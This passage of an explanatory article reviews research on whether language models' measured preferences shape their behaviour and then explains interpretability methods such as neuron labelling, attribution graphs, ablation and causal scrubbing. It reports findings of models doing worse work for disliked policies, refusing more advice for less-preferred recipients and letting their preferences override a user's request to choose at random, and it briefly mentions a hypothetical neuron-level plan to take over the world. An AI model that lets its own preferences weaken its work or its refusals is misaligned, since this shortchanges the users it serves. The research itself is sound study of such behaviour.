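| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) | The models ignore the promised outcome |
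| Preferred outcome or the ordinary prompt from the effort test | 48.6% (45.7–51.4) | Even dispreferred outcomes had already brought out the models' best work |

The instruction to try hard improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. It had the largest effect on essays, where work done with the instruction won 84.0 per cent of comparisons, and the smallest on translations, where such work won 61.8 per cent.

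Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the gaps in utility were too small to matter. Larger gaps did not reliably lead to more wins, though the preferred side won most often, 57.3 per cent of the time, in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same study, traces the advantage in those pairs to the policy domain, where the models seem to have done worse work for policies they disliked. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not change the main result.

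### What the null result counts against

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings do not reflect desires that motivate behaviour the way similar preferences do in people, and that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. But their experiment tests together whether the model has the preference, takes the offer seriously, and writes better when a preferred outcome is at stake. If the essay does not improve, any of these assumptions could be false.

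The last assumption is the most doubtful. A conscientious translator may prefer one charity to another but translate equally well for both. Training a model to be helpful could have a similar effect, because it rewards good work whatever the user's purpose. The test may also fail to distinguish real preferences from artefacts of the questions. Saving more lives is among the most stable preferences these models express, yet they wrote no better to save 1,000 people than when nothing was at stake.

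The instruction to try hard improved the models' work, so they had not been doing their best in every sense. But the instruction also changed the request by telling them not to produce "a default or merely adequate essay". Essays became about 17 words longer and incident reports about 66 words longer, and both used more rare words. The models may have been doing their best at the ordinary request and then attempted a more ambitious one. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that a similar instruction did not raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, where the right answers do not change. That is why the researchers turned to writing tasks.

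It is also unclear whether the models believed the offer. A reader of the post suggested that the models could probably tell it was fake. The reply was that promising harmful outcomes did change the models' work, and that their written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. But a promise to fund bioweapons research could make a model hold back even if it didn't believe the sponsor existed.

The result is good evidence that fitted utilities do not work as general incentives for these models on these tasks. Even at the top of the 95 per cent interval, the preferred outcome's advantage over chance would be 3.6 percentage points, less than one-seventh of the advantage from the instruction to try hard. The result is weaker evidence that the models lack preferences, and hardly any evidence of that on the behavioural reading, where a preference is a pattern of choices.

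### Advice, refusals and persistence

Preferences may still affect what a model recommends or refuses to do. When Slama and colleagues asked models which of two recipients a user should donate to, the models' advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When they asked how to divide $100,000, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. But the first question resembles the one used to measure the preferences, and it acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have led the models to use their own preferences.

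All five models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they preferred less. Three of them gave different reasons as well, calling the donation a personal decision in 96 to 99 per cent of refusals involving the most preferred recipients, compared with 51 to 61 per cent for the least preferred.

The effects on task performance were much weaker. Slama and colleagues gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a named recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest positive correlation, accuracy rose only from 88.9 to 89.5 per cent between the least and most preferred recipients. Preferences had no detectable effect on longer tasks that required tools, but the researchers ran too few trials to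 rule out a small one.

They suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress preferences when a model is helping a user. If so, preferences could have more influence when a request is ambiguous. The preferences may instead be shallow associations learned in training, with little effect on behaviour. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences influenced their choices even when users asked them to ignore those preferences. Models rated 100 leisure activities and then, in separate conversations, were asked to pick one of two activities at random for a group of friends. The correlation between GPT-5.5's rating of an activity and how often it picked that activity was 0.82. Giving the model a clock as a source of randomness reduced the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often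 decided how to interpret the time after reading it. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. The ratings were similar to the model's judgements of what would be good for the user, so concern for the user may explain some of the effect.

In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues asked models to send money with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts. The models tried more often for recipients they rated highly, with correlations from 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures are imprecise because each model had at most 17 recipients, but they suggest that a model's preferences can affect how persistently it tries.

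In these studies, preferences predict a model's choices better than they predict how well it writes or answers questions. The choices include whether to retry a failed transfer or give up, recommending a charity, and refusing a request. Preferences may therefore matter mainly when a model has to decide between options, although the studies also used different models and outcomes, which could also explain the difference.

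### Stating the range of a preference

A report of a model's preferences should state the conditions under which researchers measured them. These include the version of the model, the options, their wording and order, any persona the model was given (preferences can change with it), whether the model reasoned before answering, and whether it could give a neutral answer. If the researchers tested several contexts, they should report separately how stable the ranking was and how stable the exchange rates were.

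The report should give the size of each effect on other behaviour. For a null result, it should give the largest effect that the data still allow. It should also list important kinds of behaviour that the researchers did not test.

A short version of the explanation for one of Zhou and Ackerman's models could be: "When Qwen3.6 Plus had to choose, without reasoning, between saving people from different countries, one ranking predicted 93.5 per cent of its held-out choices. Preferred outcomes did not reliably improve its work on four writing tasks. We did not test its advice to donors." A company that uses the model to write essays would have little reason to worry about the ranking, but a charity that uses it to advise donors would need to test that advice.

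## Explaining a behaviour by the network's parts

A charity that knows which recipients a model favours can predict the model's advice, but it still does not know how the network arrives at that advice. A mechanistic explanation gives the steps. To build one, a researcher:

1. chooses the units into which to divide the computation, such as neurons
2. labels the units, describing what each responds to or what it adds to the output
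3. finds the units that matter for the behaviour
4. traces how those units affect one another
5. states the algorithm they carry out together.

The order of the steps can vary, and researchers often find the important units first and label only those. The best-known case in which they completed every step is a small network that adds numbers.

### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 20 is 120, which is 7 hours past a full turn, so the answer is 7. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to do this addition on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised the answers for those pairs and only much later began to get the others right. The researchers then worked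 out how it calculated the answers to the pairs it had not seen.

The useful units were waves. The network represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and k sets how far round the circle the point moves when a increases by 1. The network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

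To add a and b, the network multiplies their waves and combines the products, using the identity

cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)),

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives every possible answer c a logit of roughly

Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where each αₖ is a positive weight.

For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1, its maximum. For a wrong answer, no cosine reaches 1, because 113 is prime and so k(a + b − c) cannot be a multiple of it.

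A single frequency would therefore be enough in principle, but the right answer would win by a very small margin. In the 100 + 20 example, with k = 14, the wrong answer 15 is 8 away from the right one. Since 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn, the cosine for 15 is 0.9985, compared with 1 for the right answer. The other frequencies separate the two answers. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5, the answer 15 scores about 1.4, and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

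Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. They found the waves in the weights, and the formula explained about 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. The network performed much worse when they removed any of the five frequencies, and slightly better when they removed everything else. The account is algorithmic because another network could carry out the same steps with different neurons.

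Later in 2023, *The Clock and the Pizza*, by Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues, reported a second algorithm in similar networks. A "clock" network multiplies waves, as above. A "pizza" network averages the points for a and b on the circle. The average lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b, so it still identifies the answer. However, its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite each other. The logits of a pizza network therefore depend on a − b as well as on a + b, so researchers can tell the two algorithms apart. Fairly small changes to the architecture determined which one a network learned, and some networks used both. An explanation of one network may therefore not apply to another that does the same task equally well.

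### Choosing the units

There is no known formula to look for in a language model, so choosing the units is harder. In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Each neuron in the MLP computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number back to the stream.

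Researchers first studied individual neurons, but many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. If so, the meaningful units are directions in the activations, and researchers need another tool to find them.

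One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, which writes an activation vector x as

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error,

where each dᵢ is a feature's direction, each fᵢ is how active that feature is, and most of the fᵢ are zero. The error is whatever the features fail to reproduce. A small error can still matter. Suppose the activations are (3, 4, 1) and the features give (3, 4, 0). The error is only 4 per cent of the squared length of the vector, but if a later layer depends on the third number, the features leave out exactly what that layer uses.

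*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with a reconstruction from one of the leading autoencoders of the time usually made a language model as poor at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A circuit that runs through several layers needs several autoencoders, and their errors can add up.

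A transcoder is similar, but it imitates a computation. It predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a few active features. This makes it easier to trace how features in one layer affect those in the next. However, its predictions also have some error, and it may reach the same output as the MLP by different steps.

Neurons have no reconstruction error because they are part of the network. Their supposed disadvantage was that too many of them would be involved in a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model pairs of unfinished sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The behaviour to explain was how much the model favoured "are" over "is", measured as the difference between the two logits.

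Arora and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by how strongly the logit difference responds to a small change in that activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "parents" and 1 for "parent", and the logit difference rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, the neuron's score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the others to their average activation. About 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 in the model, reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. Circuits made of neurons were about as small as those made of autoencoder features.

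Two choices produced this result. First, Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of many neurons, and switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they replaced the usual scoring method, which averages several estimates of a neuron's effect, with one that treats certain non-linear steps as fixed and needs only one estimate. Neurons had seemed a poor choice partly because of how researchers had measured them.

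However, the test sentences follow simple templates, and the model's attention kept working normally while Arora and colleagues removed neurons. The 200 neurons therefore explain what the MLPs contribute to verb agreement, but not how attention brings the subject's number to the verb.

| Unit | What it describes | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A number that the MLP itself computes | Activations that do not fit the neuron's label |
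| Autoencoder feature | A direction in the activations at one point | The reconstruction error, and how the network computed the activations |
| Transcoder feature | A step in an imitation of the MLP | The imitation's error, and whether the MLP takes the same steps |

### Scoring a label

Nobody can label hundreds of thousands of units by hand, so researchers use language models. They give one model passages marked with a neuron's activation at each token, and it writes a label. They give a second model the label and new passages without the activations, and it predicts the activation at each token. The researchers then compare the predictions with the real activations. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance that the label explains.

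Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on "Titanic", 6 on each of three words about other sea voyages, and 0 on four unrelated words. The second model might predict 10 for the first word and 0 for the rest if it is given the label "the Titanic". The correlation is 0.66, so this label explains 44 per cent of the variance. If the label is "the Titanic and, less strongly, other sea voyages", the model might predict 10 for "Titanic", 5 for each of the three voyage words, and 0 for the rest. That label explains 99 per cent. The first label would fail a test that required 50 per cent, even though it correctly names what the neuron responds to most.

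The score also depends on the passages. If they contain only the strongest activations and unrelated text, they leave out the voyage words and the first label looks perfect. A harder test is to write new text that should activate the neuron if the label is right, and see whether it does. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this kind, called input synthesis, in addition to predicting activations.

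Even an accurate label of a neuron's inputs can miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in a Llama model that is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics seem unrelated until one looks at the output. The tool is John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of the neuron's inputs had not mentioned John at all. (High scores can also occur in networks that nobody has trained, so a good score doesn't show that the network learned the concept.)

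### Are most neurons readable?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong explanation and that researchers can study neurons directly. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), an early paper on circuits that presented one in InceptionV1 as an example of superposition. He now rejects that reading and thinks the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects V shapes, which cats' faces and the fronts of cars share. He also retrained InceptionV1 with a better architecture but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the new version.

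He proposes that neurons that still seem to have several meanings develop through a process called recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected an arbitrary mixture.

The most widely quoted figures are for the language model Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. From preliminary audits, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model.

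The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures measure different things, as the newsletter thezvi also points out. The 2023 figure came from a prediction test. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, GPT-4 wrote short explanations that captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. The 2026 figure is an estimate of how many jobs each pole has. The Titanic example shows how far the two measures can differ. It resembles a real neuron that Cammarata describes, whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. He would say that this neuron has one main job, but a short label for it could fail the 2023 test. Counting poles also raises the 2026 figure, since a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two poles with one job each.

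A better comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern tools and judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points. So most of the increase came from better tools and a different criterion, not from newer models being easier to read. The figures do not show how much the tools and the criterion each contributed.

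Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the criterion is too loose. He called the work interesting, but IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him calling it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata's criterion does leave a lot of room for interpretation. When a neuron has two or three meanings, he recommends counting them as a single group because he thinks the network treats them as similar. He also accepts that the exact percentage depends on what counts as one thing.

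An imaginative reader can find something in common between almost any two concepts, so a proposed common meaning is convincing only if it predicts responses that nobody used to devise it. The V-shape label does fairly well on this test, since the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction. The label "cats and cars" would predict none of this. The 90 per cent figure would be more persuasive if each label in the audit had passed a similar test.

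Shone and Dunlap provide some independent support. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This is evidence against arbitrary mixtures in the output, though it also depends on a judgement about which concepts are related. A neuron could still add unrelated concepts on different occasions.

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were correct. Understanding some of what each neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act in combination. In his example, a neuron that detects pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and nobody could tell this from either label. Cammarata expects neurons to become easier to understand as researchers explain more of them, because each explanation limits what the surrounding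 neurons could be doing. He also suggests, though he calls the idea highly speculative, that studying neurons in this way might be most of what interpretability needs.

The number of neurons involved makes the problem harder. Tigges and colleagues showed that when one model used only its strongest neurons at each token, its prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. This study is a post from a new research group, and other researchers have yet to check it.

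These numbers are consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found. Their circuit accounts for one choice between two verb forms, whereas a model needs the larger number of neurons to keep all its predictions nearly unchanged. Readable neurons are therefore most useful for explaining a narrow behaviour. Ruling out a hidden plan requires understanding far more of them, including how they combine.

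### From connected units to an explanation

Researchers draw attribution graphs to see how units combine. The nodes of a graph are the units active on one prompt, and its arrows show how much each unit contributed to the activation of later units and to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

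Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder whose features can contribute to the output of several later layers, and used it in place of the model's MLPs. For each prompt, they added error terms so that the replacement's output matched the real model's exactly. They also kept the attention patterns the model had computed, which made the effect of one feature on another simple to calculate. They removed unimportant nodes, grouped features with similar labels by hand, and tested the resulting account by suppressing or boosting groups of features in the original model.

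One of their prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, an intermediate step that did not appear in the reply. The Texas features, together with features for capitals, then led to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues later obtained similar results in Llama without a transcoder. They found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the model's answer.

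In another prompt, the researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that the researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with a different rhyme.

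Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts themselves and judged what was "satisfying" without a fixed threshold, so the figure does not measure how much of the model's behaviour they could explain. Even in the successful cases, they say, the explanation covers only a small part of what the model computed. The error terms have no labels, and the method takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

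An attribution graph also describes a single prompt. A graph of the message with the story and the table might help to explain that one reply by showing features for fiction leading to the opening of a story. To explain why the model usually prefers stories, a researcher would need graphs for many pairs of tasks, in both orders, and evidence that the same units have the same effect in most of them. If only a quarter of the graphs were clear, the explanation might hold only for the kinds of message that are easiest to trace, so the researcher should report how many graphs failed and which tasks they involved.

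## Testing a circuit by intervention

Proposing a circuit means claiming that its parts produce a behaviour and the rest of the network does not. The obvious test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. Researchers can then ablate the circuit instead and leave the rest intact.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Both tests need a number for how strongly the network shows the behaviour. For verb agreement, this was the difference between the logits of "are" and "is", averaged over many sentences. Let m(M) be the score of the full model, m(C) the score when only the circuit is intact, m(R) the score when only the rest is intact, and m(∅) the score when everything is ablated. Arora and colleagues then define

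Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(R) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower score means a more complete circuit.

Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.2, the circuit alone 3.2 and the rest alone 1.1. Faithfulness is high, at 3.0/3.3 = 0.91. But completeness is 0.9/3.3 = 0.27, so the network still produces 27 per cent of the behaviour without the circuit, and the researcher has missed some of the parts that produce it.

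The two shares also suggest how the parts combine. If each part added its own contribution, the shares would sum to 1, and the rest of the network would produce only 9 per cent of the behaviour. Here they sum to 1.18, so some parts outside the circuit probably duplicate what the circuit does. A sum well below 1 would suggest that parts inside and outside the circuit have an effect only together.

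The whole network trivially passes both tests, so a circuit should also be minimal. To check whether it needs a part v, the researcher removes v and measures the change in the score. Two parts that do the same job would both look useless in this test, because each covers for the other. The minimality score therefore allows the researcher to remove a set K of other parts first:

|m(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − m(C \ K)|.

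Suppose a circuit scores 3.2 with either or both of two parts, but 0.2 with neither. Removing one part alone doesn't change the score, but removing it after the other is gone lowers the score by 3.0. A circuit is therefore called minimal if, for every part, there is some set K of other parts such that removing the part after removing K changes the score by a large amount.

### The indirect-object circuit

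These three criteria come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper explains how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, chooses the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. One way to find it is to list the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Across 100,000 sentences made from 15 templates, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names.

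Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit among the attention heads of GPT-2 small. Each attention layer has 12 heads, which work in parallel and move different information between tokens. The researchers started at the output. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names, and recorded how much the logit difference changed. They then looked for the heads that influenced the important ones, and so on back towards the input. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads.

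| Heads | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Look back from the second "John" to the first and record where it is |
| Induction | 4 | Record the same thing by way of "went" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Carry this record to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
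| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Help to supply the name if the name movers are missing |

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, but two attend equally to both names and copy both. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, but they did not test this.

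Ablation alone would have suggested that the name movers hardly matter, although they do most of the copying in the intact model. Similarly, Gemma's choices between tasks persisted after the probe's direction was removed, but the intact model may still use that direction.

### How the circuit did on its own tests

When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference was 3.10, 87 per cent of the full model's. They calculated this percentage by dividing by the full model's score, without subtracting the score of a fully ablated model. They left all the MLPs intact, and the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The result therefore shows that the circuit's heads are nearly sufficient when all the MLPs work normally.

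Their test of completeness was stricter than the formula above. They required the circuit and the full model to keep similar scores after both had lost the same set K of the circuit's parts, whatever K was:

|m(C \ K) − m(M \ K)| should be small for every K.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested a sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced only small differences between the circuit and the full model. But when they built up K, the set of removed heads, one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the full model's score. The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the test, and the sets that made it fail mixed heads from several classes in no obvious pattern. In the minimality test, removing each head changed the circuit's score by at least 1 per cent of the full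 model's score for some K, though many heads changed it by little more than that.

A simpler circuit, with only 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers, shows why faithfulness alone is not enough. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. But when whole classes of heads were removed, the full model kept far more of the behaviour than the 13-head circuit did.

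Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect (0.4 per cent). They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the prediction could still have failed.

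### Choices that change the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) rescored the same circuit in several reasonable ways. Some scores were above 100 per cent and others were below zero.

The value that replaces an ablated activation partly determines which behaviour a circuit has to explain. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of reference inputs, and resampling sets it to its value on another input. Later parts of the network may rely on an activation's usual level, so setting it to 0 can disrupt much more than the behaviour in question. Mean ablation and resampling keep whatever is the same in all the inputs. In the indirect-object task, every sentence calls for a name, so a circuit must include the parts that make the next word a name if it is tested with zero ablation, but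 need not if it is tested with mean ablation.

Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates the proportion of letters so far that are x. One of its connections carries only the position of each letter. This connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it unchanged because the positions are the same in every input. Three automatic search methods that used resampling had seemed to make mistakes when earlier researchers judged them against the zero-ablation circuit, but they made none when judged against the resampling circuit.

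Resampling can also insert misleading information. In a task about which of three sports an athlete plays, a fully mean-ablated model had about one-third accuracy, which is chance level. When resampling instead inserted activations from an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to zero.

Researchers can ablate either nodes, which are whole components, or edges, which are connections between two components. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one component receives. At the level of heads and MLPs, GPT-2 small has 158 nodes, counting the input and output, but about 32,000 edges, so describing a circuit by its edges makes a much more specific claim. Wang and colleagues described the connections between their heads but tested only the heads. When Miller and colleagues tested the connections at the token positions that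 the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 per cent, which means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, perhaps because it leaves out parts that work against that name.

A circuit's score also depends on which output is measured. A logit difference compares only two words, so a circuit could score perfectly while ranking an unrelated word, such as "banana", above both names. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It defines faithfulness as 1 − KL/KL₀, where KL₀ is the divergence when every connection is cut.

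A circuit's average score can hide large differences between sentences, and it depends on how the average is calculated. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The circuit recovers 75 per cent on the first sentence and 200 per cent on the second, an average of 137.5 per cent. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging raised the circuit's score substantially. They also found that scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. Because the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, they recommend reporting the worst cases as well.

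### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Ablation can show that a part matters, but not what its activations represent. An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test a hypothesis about what they represent. The researcher proposes an algorithm, specifies which activations hold each of its variables, and predicts exactly what the network should output when some of those activations are replaced with ones from another input.

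Take a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The proposed algorithm calculates s = a + b and then s + c, and the researcher believes that a certain group of activations holds s. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). Here s = 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 6, 5). Here s = 10 and the output is 15.
3. Make the swap in the algorithm by keeping c = 3 from the base input and setting s to 10. The result is 13.
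4. Make the same swap in the network by pasting the group's activations from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the network's output with 13.

Other outputs would point to other explanations:

| Output after the swap | What the group seems to hold |
|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing that the network uses |
| 9 | a |
| 10 | b |
| 12 | b + c |
| 13 | a + b |
| 15 | The whole sum |

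Ablating the group would spoil the answer in every case except the first, so it could not tell the others apart.

One match could be luck, so the researcher repeats the test with many pairs of inputs. If corresponding swaps in the algorithm and the network always have the same effect, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied this standard to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). In practice, researchers report the share of swaps that match. This share covers only the pairs they tried, and a guarantee for all inputs needs a proof. Another algorithm might also match the network just as well.

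Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the S-inhibition heads. They thought these heads carry two signals about "John", the name itself and its position in the sentence. They patched in the heads' outputs from sentences in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong person. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 when only the name signal was wrong. It fell to −0.99 when only the position signal was wrong, which means the model gave "John" the higher logit, and to −3.16 when both were wrong. These results show that the heads rely more on position than on the name, whereas ablation would have shown only that the heads matter.

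In the two-task case, suppose the proposed algorithm scores both tasks and picks the one with the higher score. If the researcher replaces the story's score with the score of a legal summary, which has a lower utility than the table, the model should make the table.

### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed causal scrubbing in 2022. The method uses swaps that should leave the output unchanged if the explanation is correct. As Miller and colleagues describe it, the researcher replaces activations with ones from randomly chosen inputs that are equivalent under the explanation. For example, if a part only detects whether a number is even, its activation on 18 should work just as well when the input is 4.

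In the network that adds three numbers, the explanation is that one group of activations holds a + b and another holds c. To scrub the run on (1, 2, 3), the researcher replaces the a + b group with its activations on another input where a + b = 3, such as (3, 0, 8), and the c group with its activations on another input where c = 3, such as (7, 5, 3). The researcher replaces all other parts, which the explanation treats as irrelevant, with their activations on any inputs. If the explanation is correct, the output should still be 6.

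Suppose the network has a flaw and adds 1 whenever a is greater than b, using information stored in the a + b group. The normal output for (1, 2, 3) is still 6, but the scrubbed output is 7, because a is greater than b in (3, 0, 8). This shows that the group holds information the explanation left out. Ablating the rest of the network would not reveal this, because it leaves the group's activations unchanged. Scrubbing tests whether the parts outside the circuit are irrelevant, as ablation does, but it also tests the descriptions of all the parts inside the circuit at once.

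Wang and colleagues made one swap of this kind by hand. They believed that the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on the position of the first "John" and not the name. Patching in these heads' outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position barely changed the logit difference. Patching in outputs from sentences where the position was changed reduced it almost as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did.

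Full scrubbing takes a lot of computation because it treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues left it out of their experiments for this reason. A vague explanation can also pass too easily. If the explanation is that a group of activations depends on the entire input, the only equivalent input is the original one, so the swap changes nothing. A pass is stronger evidence when the explanation allows many different replacements.

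### When the score favours a worse circuit

Despite these alternatives, faithfulness under ablation remains a common way to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues asked whether this measure can rank a circuit above another of the same size that reproduces the model's behaviour better.

They used ten small models with known mechanisms and four tasks in pretrained language models: the indirect-object task, choosing a later year, completing Python documentation and forming acronyms. They took the known or published circuit for each task and replaced anywhere from one part to three-quarters of its parts with parts from outside the circuit, making up to 30 random versions at each level of replacement. All the circuits for a task were therefore the same size, and no search method had influenced them.

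Each circuit received two scores. One was its faithfulness on 100 prompts, based on the KL divergence. The other was how often its answer matched the full model's on 100 new prompts, always with resampling as the ablation. (For the year task, the circuit only had to give a valid later year.) Geng and colleagues call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with higher faithfulness did worse on the new prompts. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs in the pretrained models for each ablation used to measure faithfulness.

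| Circuits compared | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, indirect object | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Altered, later year | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Altered, documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Altered, acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |
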